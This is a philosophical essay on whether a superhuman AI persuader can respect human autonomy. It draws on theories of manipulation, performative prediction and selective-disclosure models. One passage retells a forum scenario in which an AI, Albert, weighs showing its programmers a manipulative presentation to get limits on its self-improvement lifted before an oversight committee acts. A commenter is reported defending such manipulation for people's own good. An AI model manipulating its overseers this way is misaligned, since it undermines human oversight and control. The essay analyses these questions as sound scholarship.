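# Can a Superhuman Persuader Respect Human Autonomy?

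## Autonomy, persuasion and the gap between speaker and listener

In ordinary advice, the adviser supplies information and the other person makes the decision. This arrangement depends partly on the adviser's ignorance. A doctor or financial planner can guess how a client will respond to a given fact, but often guesses wrong. Can an adviser who knows exactly how someone will react to anything it says still leave the decision to them? Suppose someone is considering a job in another city. The adviser could tell them thirty true and relevant things about the move but has time for only five, and it knows which five would lead them to accept the job and which five would lead them to refuse it. It tells no lies and applies no pressure, and the person thinks the matter over before choosing.

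No human adviser has such foresight. But people now take advice from AI systems, which may come to predict them far better than friends or professionals do, so the question has become practical. Whether the choice in the example still belongs to the person who makes it depends first on what autonomy is.

### Theories of autonomy

A person is autonomous when their own reasoning and values govern what they believe and choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements into two groups. Competency conditions require abilities such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity conditions require that the desires and values people act on be, in some sense, their own. Autonomy in this sense differs from freedom, since a prisoner may have desires that are entirely his own, while someone at liberty may act on desires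 that another person put there. The entry also distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have, from an ideal of complete independence from distorting influence, which perhaps nobody reaches. The ideal is of little help in judging advisers, because every conversation would fall short of it.

Much of the philosophical dispute is about what makes a motive a person's own, and one family of theories holds that it is the person's approval of the motive. These theories are modeled on Harry Frankfurt's 1971 work, which distinguished first-order desires to do something from second-order desires to have a desire. Course notes from Pomona College use Frankfurt's example of a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' cravings so as to understand them, but has no wish to take drugs. The doctor has a second-order desire but lacks a second-order volition, which is the wish that a particular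 desire move him to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has such a volition, but the craving is stronger. A willing addict, delighted with the craving, takes the drug of his own free will on Frankfurt's view, even though he could not have stopped. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but later writers adopted his account as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Gerald Dworkin built a similar theory on two conditions, which Vice (1999) sets out in *Personal Autonomy*. Authenticity requires that people identify with their beliefs, desires and values after critical reflection, and procedural independence requires that no outside influence make this identification alien to them. Dworkin later dropped the requirement that people identify with their motives and asked only that they be able to raise the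 question of whether they do.

Procedural independence guards against cases where, for example, a hypnotist implants both a desire and the approval of it, so that the two match perfectly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* calls this the problem of manipulation, and historical theories respond by asking how the person came to have the motive. Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) starts from the observation that nobody's will is self-made, so an outside cause cannot by itself disqualify a value. Its test, which Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) quotes in full, is roughly whether the person resisted the way the desire developed, or would have resisted if they had attended to it. On such a theory, two people with the same desires and the same opinions of them can differ in autonomy if one reached them by reflection and the other through brainwashing.

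Relational theories also consider a person's standing among other people. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, distinguishes causal versions, in which relationships help people develop and exercise autonomy, from constitutive versions, in which social position is part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana defends a constitutive version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, she requires "de facto power and authority" over the choices that shape one's life. A slave lacks that power, even if the slave's desires are settled and well considered. On a theory like Oshana's, examining the listener's thinking is not enough to settle whether an adviser has respected autonomy, because the adviser's power over the listener also matters.

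People can approve of their motives, and have come by them honestly, while being badly wrong about the world. Some philosophers think this also makes them less self-governing. On the "reasons-responsive" theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), people govern themselves only if their motives respond to a sufficiently wide range of the reasons that actually exist. Other theories require only that people be able to evaluate their motives in light of their other beliefs, true or false. An adviser who corrects a listener's mistake can make the listener more autonomous on the first view, while on the second the correction may help the listener greatly without increasing their autonomy.

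### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

To measure how chatbots affect people, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change someone's beliefs or behaviour, and sorts it by its effect on the person's reasoning. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. The persuader's goals are open, and the attempt succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation intended to cause a false belief. Coercion is separate because it forcibly restricts the person's options.

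A doctor who wants a reluctant patient to take a drug would be using rational persuasion if they explained the benefits and side effects and answered questions. Telling the patient that the drug has no side effects, when it has several, would be deception. Threatening to end all other treatment unless the patient complies would be coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes an example of manipulation from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which the doctor makes it clear that they will be upset if the patient refuses, and the patient, unconvinced but intimidated, agrees in order to stay on good terms.

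The doctor's show of displeasure fits the DeepMind definition poorly. The patient still reasons well enough, but now has the doctor's displeasure to consider. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". By that criterion, the doctor looks more like a mild coercer. Faden, Beauchamp and King instead place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion on a scale of pressure. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition, and the main proposals differ even on what makes an influence manipulative.

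Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is unaware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits much online design but not nagging or guilt trips, which are easy to notice. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, borrows the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing, even though visitors may know exactly what the smell is for. Klenk also asks what has to be hidden: the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or how the message was produced. On the last reading, any AI-generated message whose origin is not disclosed would be manipulative.

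Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little besides subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, since people who are flattered or emotionally blackmailed still think about what they are told. Read more loosely, to include any non-rational influence, it also covers graphic warnings about smoking and even dressing up for a job interview. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation finds serious difficulties with both readings, though it grants that manipulation is somehow hostile to reason.

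Robert Noggle's 1996 account defines that hostility more exactly. Beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and an emotion should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards as the manipulator understands them. Because there is a standard for attention, a speaker can manipulate while saying only true things, by dwelling on a minor point until the listener thinks of little else. Peer pressure is harder for Noggle to explain, because a newcomer who drinks to keep a room in a fraternity house may have no false belief or misplaced emotion.

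For Klenk, influence is manipulative when it aims at some effect and the influencer did not choose the method out of a wish to reveal reasons to the other person. *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives the case of a politician who cares nothing for the environment, notices that voters do, offers them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election. The voters respond to the arguments as they should, but Klenk still calls this manipulation because the politician chose the arguments to win votes. The account also applies to machines, without assuming anything about their intentions. A recommender system works manipulatively if its function is to hold attention and revealing reasons is no part of that function.

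The three proposals differ on what would make the adviser in the job example manipulative. For Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, the answer depends largely on whether the listener knows that the adviser is forecasting reactions. For Noggle, it depends on whether the adviser expects its five facts to leave a one-sided impression. Under Klenk's definition, even a balanced set of facts could be manipulative if the adviser picked them for the decision they would produce. Klenk's definition is the broadest, and adopting it would settle by definition much of what is in dispute about a superhuman adviser. From here on, manipulation therefore has the narrower sense of influence that works by bypassing or subverting the listener's reasoning, and rational persuasion means influence that works by giving reasons and evidence which the listener can assess and reject.

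Definitions of manipulation also differ on whether to include bad results. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always does "process harm", because it fails to respect a person's deliberation even when it doesn't change their mind, and they count harmful outcomes separately. They contrast this with Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits manipulative techniques only when these cause significant harm or are likely to. Autonomy is mainly a question of process, because an adviser could take a decision away from someone even while leading them to an excellent one.

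### Three parts of the capability gap

In this report, "capability gap" means the adviser's lead over the listener. Its first part is knowledge of the subject. The second is the ability to predict how this particular listener will respond to each thing the adviser might say. The third is how many arguments the adviser can produce, and how fast, compared with the time the listener has to examine them.

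In everyday life, a speaker can have greater expertise, insight into the listener, or the ability to overwhelm him with material, without having the other two. A kidney specialist knows far more about kidneys than the patient does, but may have no idea which remark will frighten him. The patient's wife of forty years may know exactly which remark will, even if she knows nothing about kidneys. A company that answers a customer's complaint with two thousand pages of documents can overwhelm the customer without any special expertise or insight into him.

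Distinguishing between advantages in knowledge, prediction and volume is useful because each affects the listener differently and calls for a different remedy. Someone who knows much less than the speaker has to take claims on trust. A speaker who can predict the listener's reactions can choose among true claims by their effect, although this does not make false claims harder to check. A speaker who produces many arguments can leave the listener without time to check them all, even if the listener could check any one of them. Keeping personal data from an adviser should narrow its lead in prediction without reducing its expertise. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings...* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, describes a contest in which researchers held AI systems to the same number of words per message as human debaters. Such a limit removes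 much of the advantage in volume but does not affect the systems' knowledge. Other experimenters, whose work Akbulut and colleagues review, also treat tailoring a message to its reader and filling it with facts as separate ways of persuading.

In practice the parts reinforce one another. A speaker who knows more has more true statements to choose from, which makes foresight more useful, because foresight does little for a speaker with only one thing to say.

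### What counts as a superhuman persuader

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, sorts persuasive ability into rough tiers. The first is the median human, and the second is the median professional at their own work, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating. The third is peak human ability, for which Linch's examples include Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion. Superhuman persuasion is meaningfully better than this peak in several important dimensions. It doesn't have to be irresistible or use "cognitive exploits", inputs that hijack human thinking as a software exploit hijacks a program. An example would be an AI substantially better than Clinton at politics, rather than a hypnosis machine.

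Linch counts lies, emotional pressure, misleading selections of true facts, mass campaigns and the slow building of relationships as persuasion. The definition excludes only crude coercion, such as a robot pointing a gun, and crude payment. The tiers therefore rank systems by effectiveness, regardless of method. A system could reach the top tier by lying brilliantly, and the objection to it would then be familiar. A system that got there with true statements and sound arguments would be a harder case for a theory of autonomy.

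Here, a "superhuman persuader" means a system clearly better than the best humans at changing beliefs or choices across most settings, a somewhat higher bar than Linch's "several important dimensions". This definition compares one persuader with another, while the capability gap is between a speaker and a listener, so a speaker can meet one standard without the other. A parent is far more capable than a small child without being a superhuman persuader. Conversely, a superhuman persuader might know no more about kidneys than the specialist it is talking to, but still know which remark would change the specialist's mind.

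## The argument that a good enough predictor decides what its listener believes

The adviser in the job example tells no lies, yet it can pick the five facts that will settle the matter. Perhaps an adviser with such foresight takes the decision over whatever it says, and can respect the other person's autonomy only by keeping quiet. Several writers on AI have made parts of this argument, usually in passing. In full it has five premises:

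1. The persuader can predict what the listener will believe after each message it might send.
2. The truthful messages available to it lead to different beliefs.
3. Whoever knowingly picks the message therefore decides the belief.
4. If someone else decides what a person believes about a matter, the person is not autonomous about it.
5. Silence does not decide the belief.

Therefore a persuader that respects the listener's autonomy must abstain, which means deliberately not influencing the listener's view of the matter.

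Premise 1 makes the persuader's choice informed. Premise 2 makes the choice matter, because if every message led to the same belief, the persuader could not choose what the listener believes. How often Premise 2 holds is largely a question for experiments. Premises 3 and 4 are philosophical claims, and both depend on what it means to "decide" a belief.

### A patient and four messages

Suppose a patient is weighing an operation that nine in ten people survive. The AI system advising her can predict her reaction to anything it might tell her.

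| What the adviser tells her | What she decides |
|---|---|
| 90 percent of patients survive | She accepts |
| 10 percent of patients die | She refuses |
| Both figures | She accepts |
| Nothing | She refuses |

The imaginary patient's reaction to the two wordings is plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation mentions evidence that patients choose an operation more often when told of a 90 percent survival rate than when told of a 10 percent fatality rate. The two figures are equivalent, so the adviser does not deceive her by using either one. But it knows which one leads her to consent, so by premise 3 it decides whether she comes to believe that the operation is worth the risk.

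Giving her both figures doesn't solve this problem, because the adviser knows she will accept then too. Only silence seems to leave the decision to her, but the adviser also foresees that she will refuse if it says nothing.

Human surgeons face a milder form of the problem, since they have to word the risk somehow. Some defenders of "nudges" (small changes in how a choice looks that push people one way) argue that deliberate framing is not manipulative because some framing is often unavoidable. But a surgeon can choose a wording without choosing it for its effect. The adviser's position is worse because it knows how every wording, including the most balanced one, would affect this particular patient.

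### Two statements of the argument

A story in the forum thread *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?* illustrates the core of the argument. Albert, a young AI, discovers that a rival is improving itself faster, and wants its programmers to lift the limits on its own self-improvement. It prepares an accurate slide presentation, but predicts that the programmers will watch it and still wait for an oversight committee, as their contract requires. It then prepares a second presentation, which echoes horror films they have seen and exploits their poor grasp of exponential growth. Albert predicts that this one will persuade them. The question is which presentation it should show.

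A commenter with the username VAuroch replied that anyone who can reliably predict your actions from their own responses, as this AI can, "cannot help but manipulate you", because merely providing information influences you in a known way. Even choosing slides over plain text would count as manipulation if the AI foresaw a different reaction. VAuroch was defending the manipulation of people for their own good when sound evidence fails to move them, and did not recommend silence, so the comment is awkward support for the case for abstention. If every message is manipulative, calling the horror-film slides manipulative doesn't identify anything wrong with them in particular.

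Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, traces the difficulty to the way people think about free will. Byrnes works on the safety of AI that resembles the human brain, and wanted a definition of manipulation precise enough to build into such a system. He argues that people ordinarily think of a person's choices as starting with that person, with no earlier cause. Explanations that make a choice predictable seem to reduce this freedom, so someone who attributes a food craving to a hormone from an empty stomach may feel controlled by the hormone. In this way of thinking, a person is manipulated when the causes of their action lead back to someone else's will. If Bob lies to a man about what a button does and the man presses it, people trace the action back to Bob.

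Choices have earlier causes, in biology and circumstance, and a system that models people well will represent those causes. Byrnes thinks that the better it can model someone, the less sense it makes to say that it is or isn't manipulating them. Nobody who balances a pile of rocks wonders whether the rocks are expressing themselves, and Byrnes suspects that increasingly competent AI systems will see people similarly. Human practice offers little reassurance, because people who become good at influencing others mostly use the skill. They call it inspiration or leadership and reserve "manipulation" for influence they dislike.

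Byrnes's account resembles the argument for abstention but could also undermine it. Premise 4 distinguishes beliefs that a person decides from beliefs that somebody else decides. If good prediction makes that distinction meaningless, the premise is meaningless too. Byrnes concludes that manipulation probably has no exact definition that would help in aligning AI systems, not that those systems should keep quiet.

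Several commenters on the post thought that the contrast could hold without uncaused choices. One described deception purely in terms of beliefs, preferences and effects: a speaker says something false or partial, the listener predictably forms mistaken beliefs, and the listener's actions then serve the speaker's preferences. Another borrowed from control theory, where a system controls for something if it works to shrink the gap between the current state and a target, as a thermostat does, whatever caused the target. Byrnes answered that particular examples may not need free will, but that a lifetime of thinking in those terms influences the everyday idea. He also granted that a muddled concept can have a similar, well-defined counterpart that captures much of it. That counterpart is enough for testing premises 3 and 4.

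### When predicting becomes choosing

Premise 1 faces an old difficulty, which is that a forecast can change the thing it forecasts once people hear it. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that some forecasts can influence outcomes and still match them on average. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a learning algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently, even when people respond to them abruptly and irregularly. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so a hundred times as much data cuts it about tenfold.

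Accuracy here means calibration. When the forecaster gives events a 70 percent chance, they happen 70 percent of the time, both overall and within chosen subgroups. Premise 1 requires much more, because the persuader has to know what one particular listener will believe after each message. Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can pass every calibration test while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

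Suppose that patients who are told they have an even chance of finishing a course of treatment finish it half the time, while patients who are told they are certain to finish always do. A cautious clinic tells everyone "50 percent" and is perfectly calibrated, though it cannot tell one patient from another. A confident clinic tells everyone "100 percent" and is never wrong. With finishing scored as 1 and dropping out as 0, the cautious clinic has a squared error of 0.25 on every patient and the confident clinic has an error of zero. The confident clinic knows its patients no better, but it has chosen a forecast that makes itself true. An inspector who saw only its record might think it was extremely good at judging which patients would finish. Perdomo makes the same point about data in general, that a predictor that shapes outcomes can look as though it merely foresaw them.

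Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how much room a predictor has to do this. They had digital platforms in mind, such as a video site that recommends channels. For each action f that the firm could take, they compare each participant's present data, z(u), with the data the participant would produce under that action, z_f(u). They average the distance between the two over all N participants, and performative power is the largest average that any available action could bring about:

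P = sup_f (1/N) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

*Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, gives the example of a traffic app. In that case, the measure would be how much the app could change traffic by changing its published predictions.

Performative power can be calculated for the patient alone by scoring acceptance as 1 and refusal as 0. She refuses if the adviser says nothing and accepts if she hears the survival figure, so the adviser's performative power over her is 1, the maximum on this scale. If she would refuse whatever she heard, it would be 0, however well the adviser could predict her. Suppose instead that there are ten patients, all of whom would refuse if the adviser said nothing. If the best single message would change three minds, the adviser's power is 0.3. If the adviser can send each patient a different message and change seven, it is 0.7. Hardt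 and colleagues find the same effect in their economic model, where a monopoly has the most power when it can personalise its decisions. Competition and outside options reduce that power, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes can end up with none.

A predictor with high performative power can gain by steering people as well as by learning about them. A firm that only learns takes people as they are and fits its model to past data, while a firm that steers chooses its model partly for the behaviour it will create. For example, a video site might reward creators for making uniform videos because the audiences for those videos are easier to forecast. Hardt and colleagues prove that steering offers little advantage over learning when performative power is low. When it is high, the advantage can be large, and the best "prediction" may be the one that brings about an outcome convenient for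 the firm.

The essay *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* applies this reasoning to human values. An AI assistant that guesses what its user wants for dinner could improve its score by narrowing the user's tastes to burgers and fries. One commenter objected that systems do not necessarily try to make people predictable. A recommender built to get the next click may narrow its users' tastes by accident, and clickbait may even make them harder to predict later. The commenter thought systems that pursue long-term goals were more dangerous, since these can learn to plan changes in people. Performative power measures how far a firm could move people, regardless of whether it intends to, so an investigator can estimate it without knowing the firm's goals.

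### Does foreknowledge amount to control?

Theologians faced an earlier version of this question. In the sixth century, Boethius argued that God's knowledge of what people will do doesn't force them to do it, just as watching a man walk doesn't force him to walk. That is a good answer for a predictor that only observes, but the adviser also speaks, and what it says affects what its listener believes.

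The essay *manipulation as withholding* (2016), by an anarchist writer, shows how foreknowledge can change a choice. Many people confided in the writer at high school, so the writer sometimes knew that two of them secretly liked each other. Choosing whom to invite on an outing was then no longer innocent, because each option made a romance more or less likely. "I am functionally in control whether or not I want to be," the writer says. This is partly right. If a surgeon quotes the death rate knowing that it will frighten a patient into refusing, the surgeon has some part in the refusal.

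Still, a person can be answerable for an outcome without having decided it in someone else's place. If you offer tea to a friend who always says yes, you have decided that the friend will drink tea, but the friend has decided it too. Premise 3 supports the argument only if the persuader's decision replaces the listener's.

Comparing two advisers with equal foresight shows when that happens. One gives every patient both the survival rate and the death rate, whatever it foresees. The other words the risk to get patients to agree to surgery. It tells the woman the survival rate. For a man who distrusts good news and will accept only if he hears the death rate alone, it switches to the death rate, and he agrees too. If its owners came to prefer fewer operations, it could get both patients to refuse just as easily. With the first adviser, the woman accepts and the man refuses. Their answers depend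 on what they are like, and would stay the same if the adviser's owners changed their minds about surgery.

One of Byrnes's commenters proposed a similar test, based on whether an observer can predict the listener's conclusion without knowing who the listener is. An AI that wants the world full of pink ponies will tailor its arguments so that every listener ends up in favour of them, whereas the result of honest counsel depends on the listener. The commenter saw two weaknesses. An AI might let a listener's first reactions choose between pink ponies and magenta mermaids, then push hard for the winner. Good advice also sometimes leads very different people to the same answer, as it does in arithmetic. Dependence on the listener is therefore a useful but inconclusive sign that the listener is deciding.

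A defender of premise 3 can also argue that the adviser that gives everyone both figures still picks the woman's acceptance, because it knows she will accept and could break its rule but doesn't. I think the adviser is more like a judge who applies a statute knowing which party will lose, and who could in principle ignore the law. The judge bears some responsibility for the result but has not chosen the loser.

 

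This line may be hard to find in a machine. A participant in the thread about Albert suggested that a well-designed AI would shut down as soon as it began searching for the best way to influence its programmers' predicted reactions. Another asked how that could work, since an AI that wants anything from its programmers, even information about their values, has to take their reactions into account. That is a fair question for engineers, but it does not show that presenting the horror-film slides is the same kind of act as presenting the accurate ones.

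### Does a compelling reason reduce autonomy?

Premise 4 stops looking obvious when a good argument settles the belief. Under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, rational persuasion has to survive the listener's scrutiny, and a persuader can predict the result of that scrutiny without preventing it. One commenter quoted a related point from Byrnes's earlier writing, that if the laws of physics fix a person's decision, they do so through the person's deliberation rather than bypassing it. The commenter recognised this as compatibilism, the view that people can choose freely even if everything they do has prior causes.

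*Manipulation as withholding* describes a hypothetical case in which one of two equally capable AIs finishes a proof first and sends it to the other. The proof completely determines what the recipient will conclude, but the sender has not manipulated it. When one AI is more capable and can model the other, the essay's remedy is for the more capable AI to share its advantage, including any arguments for the opposite conclusion.

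Susan Wolf's work on free will helps explain why a proof seems harmless. In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), she describes two swimmers who each see a drowning child, realise he needs help and swim out to save him. Only one of them could have done otherwise. Wolf argues that this difference need not affect how much credit they deserve. In her view, the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons is what matters, and nobody has reason to want a further ability to act against good reasons.

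Wolf was writing about responsibility for actions, but the point carries over to beliefs. A mathematician who shows a student Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes may be certain that the student will accept it. Once the student has followed every step, she cannot go on doubting the theorem, and she would be no more autonomous if she could. The mathematician decides when she comes to believe the theorem but does not decide what she comes to believe, because there is no sound proof of the opposite.

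The patient's case lacks this feature. The evidence cannot explain why she accepts after one message and refuses after another, because it is the same in both. The difference comes from the wording, which the adviser chooses. In the job example, the adviser's five facts are all genuine reasons, and the listener may respond sensibly to each, but does not scrutinize the twenty-five facts the adviser left out. Wolf's defence therefore weakens as premise 2 grows stronger. The more conclusions a persuader could lead a listener to with true statements, the less it can attribute the listener's actual conclusion to the reasons it gave.

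k polym, another of Byrnes's commenters, draws the line elsewhere. An AI may change people's plans by describing truthfully what it expects to happen, but it needs their explicit consent before it changes their preferences. This would rule out a good deal of troubling influence, and it lets an adviser correct a mistake without asking permission. The patient slips through, though. Both wordings describe the odds truthfully, and neither need alter what she wants from life, yet her decision flips.

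### Does it matter that someone arranged the causes?

People form many of their beliefs by chance. A patient may accept an operation because of a leaflet she happened to read in the waiting room, and few people would call that a violation of her autonomy. The adviser's message might have exactly the same effect on her. If the message is worse than the leaflet, it must be because an agent arranged it with a result in mind. Two thought experiments about free will help assess whether that intention matters.

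In each of Derk Pereboom's four cases, from *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Professor Plum thinks it over and then commits a murder for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control his thoughts directly. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his community trained him strictly as a child. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a universe where earlier events determine everything. In all four, Plum endorses his desires and can respond to reasons. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible, so he is not responsible in the fourth either. Pereboom thinks the argument doesn't depend on the neuroscientists' intentions, because a machine that arose by accident could take their place.

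If Pereboom is right, a superhuman persuader cannot be objectionable merely because it causes beliefs that the listener did not ultimately originate, since leaflets and parents do that too. But Pereboom argued against the kind of responsibility that makes people deserve blame. Someone could lack that responsibility and still govern their beliefs by their own reasoning and values, which is all that autonomy requires here.

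Alfred Mele's zygote case, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), is closer to the adviser. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants an event to happen thirty years later. She works out that a particular zygote will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring it about by reasoning carefully and acting on his own best judgment. She creates the zygote and never interferes again. Like the adviser, she predicts the result and chooses the input, and she bypasses nothing in Ernie's mind. Some readers feel strongly that Ernie is not free, but he could be identical to a man whose zygote formed without anyone planning it. Those readers must either explain why only one of the two men is free or accept that determinism threatens everyone's freedom. Mele takes no side on whether freedom and determinism are compatible.

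Some compatibilists insist that Ernie is free. In a 2017 paper on manipulation arguments, Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias instead look for a difference between design and chance. Had the circumstances been different, Diana would have foreseen it and designed a different zygote to produce the same event. If chance had produced the zygote, nothing would have made that correction. The event is therefore more stably connected to Diana's aim than to Ernie's reasoning. Likewise, the suspicious man's consent is more stably connected to the aim of the adviser, which switches wordings to get it, than to his own reasoning. On this account, an agent's intentions matter because an agent, unlike a leaflet, can adjust to get the same result when the listener changes.

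### The strong and weak versions

In the strong version of the argument, a persuader decides what its listener believes if it foresees the effect of its words and could have chosen others, whatever its motive. In the weaker version, it must also choose its message because of the conclusion the listener will reach.

The strong version fails. It does not distinguish an adviser that gives everyone both figures from one that picks whichever figure will lead patients to the choice it wants, although patients' values shape their answers in the first case and hardly matter in the second. It also counts a sound proof as a loss of autonomy if the teacher knows the proof will convince the student. And since the adviser also foresees the result of saying nothing, the same reasoning would leave premise 5 without support.

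The weaker version works if it is restricted. The mathematician also picks a proof because of the conclusion the student will reach, so steering cannot always be wrong. The objection applies when true statements could have led the listener to more than one conclusion and the persuader's preference determined which one the listener reached. In those cases premise 3 holds in the sense the argument needs, because the belief follows the persuader's aim even when the listener changes. Premise 4 is also plausible, because neither the evidence nor the listener's values explain the result.

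The weaker version implies a duty not to steer in such cases, but it implies a duty to abstain only if a superhuman persuader cannot speak without steering. Byrnes gives some grounds for worrying that it cannot. An AI with aims of its own might gradually shift people's norms while classing everything it said as helpful advice, and an AI that did not care what people ended up believing might explain things badly. The adviser that gives every patient both figures seems to show that speech without steering is possible, but somebody has to choose its rule. If a hospital adopted the rule because it had found that patients who hear both figures consent most often, the hospital would be steering patients even though the adviser was not.

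## How far true statements alone can steer a listener

A mathematician with a sound proof can lead a student to only one conclusion. But on most questions where people want advice, true considerations support both sides, and the adviser has to choose which to present. Premise 2 of the argument for abstention is that truthful messages can lead the listener to different beliefs. How different those beliefs can be depends on what the listener infers from the adviser's choice.

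### Selecting the facts

Suppose that 100 true facts bear on whether a new job will suit someone, 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable. The facts are independent. Each favourable fact multiplies the listener's odds that the job will suit by 1.1, and each unfavourable fact divides them by 1.1, whatever else the listener has heard. The listener starts at 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1, so after f favourable and u unfavourable facts the odds are 1.1^(f − u) to 1.

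| What the adviser reports | Listener's belief that the job will suit them |
|---|---|
| All 100 facts | 50% |
| 5 favourable facts | 62% |
| The 50 favourable facts | 99% |
| The 50 favourable facts and 10 unfavourable ones | 98% |
| The 50 unfavourable facts | 1% |

One favourable fact raises the listener's confidence in a claim only from 50 to about 52 percent, but fifty multiply the odds by about 117, which raises it to about 99 percent. Adding ten unfavourable facts to appear balanced barely weakens the effect. By varying the mix of favourable and unfavourable facts, the adviser can bring the listener's confidence to nearly any level between 1 and 99 percent.

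These figures assume the listener treats the reported facts as if they were chosen at random. A listener who knew that half the facts supported each side, and that the adviser would report only the favourable half, would learn nothing from the 50 facts and stay at 50 percent.

### Treating silence as bad news

A listener who is suspicious of omissions can sometimes leave a speaker with nothing to gain from withholding facts. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) models a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misreport them, and who earns more when the buyer buys more. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman leaves out, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything that matters. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

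Suppose used cars have inspection scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, and dealers may hide a score but not forge one. If buyers assumed a hidden score was average, they would value the car at 3, so dealers with a 4 or a 5 would show their scores. A hidden score would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so dealers with a 3 would show theirs too. Dealers with a 2 would follow, and buyers could conclude that any dealer who still hid the score had a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

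In Milgrom's proof, the salesman can always disclose everything, so he conceals a fact only if the buyer will think at least as well of the product without it. If concealment ever made the buyer think better of the product, the buyer's estimates would be too high on average, which can't happen if the buyer understands the salesman's strategy. So concealment never helps. In the job example, a listener who knows that there are 100 facts can count the 50 missing ones as unfavourable, which brings the belief back to 50 percent.

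The result needs strong assumptions. The buyer must be able to detect any withholding, which in Milgrom's model means being able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Suppose half of all dealers have never had their cars inspected, and buyers cannot tell which. A missing score may then mean only that the car was never inspected. Even perfectly rational buyers would value a car without a score at about 2.6, so dealers whose cars scored 1 or 2 would profit by withholding their scores.

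The buyer also needs time to hear everything. When the buyer can take in only k of the facts, Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k most favourable. The adviser with thirty facts and time for five is in the same position as the salesman. A rational listener assumes that each missing fact is no better than the weakest one reported, and so isn't fooled on average, but still doesn't learn the other twenty-five.

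Real listeners are less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. People get hardly any such feedback when deciding whether to have an operation or move to another city.

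A suspicious listener also needs to know which outcome the speaker favours. A car buyer knows that the dealer wants a sale, so he can take silence as bad news about the car. A patient who doesn't know whether an AI system favours surgery can't tell which way to correct for the facts it leaves out.

### Choosing what to investigate

A speaker who decides what to investigate can influence even a rational listener who hears everything the speaker finds. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must by law report the full result of any investigation, but decides which tests to order and which witnesses to call.

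Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. A perfect investigation leads her to convict the guilty 30 percent. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation that works best for the prosecutor implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and it proves the other 40 innocent. An implicated defendant is therefore as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict (the model resolves ties in the prosecutor's favour). She convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions.

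The investigation does not help the judge. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she acquitted everyone, but her 30 mistakes are now convictions of innocent people.

The prosecutor cannot change the judge's belief on average. Let q(s) be the probability that the investigation gives result s, and μ(s) the judge's belief in guilt after seeing it. By Bayes' rule, μ(s) is the probability of guilt and s together, divided by q(s). Multiplying each belief by the probability of the result that leads to it, and adding up, gives

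Σ_s q(s) μ(s) = Σ_s P(guilty and s) = P(guilty).

In the example, the judge's average belief after the investigation is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as the judge's belief at the start. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this equality is the only restriction, so some honest investigation can produce any spread of beliefs with that average.

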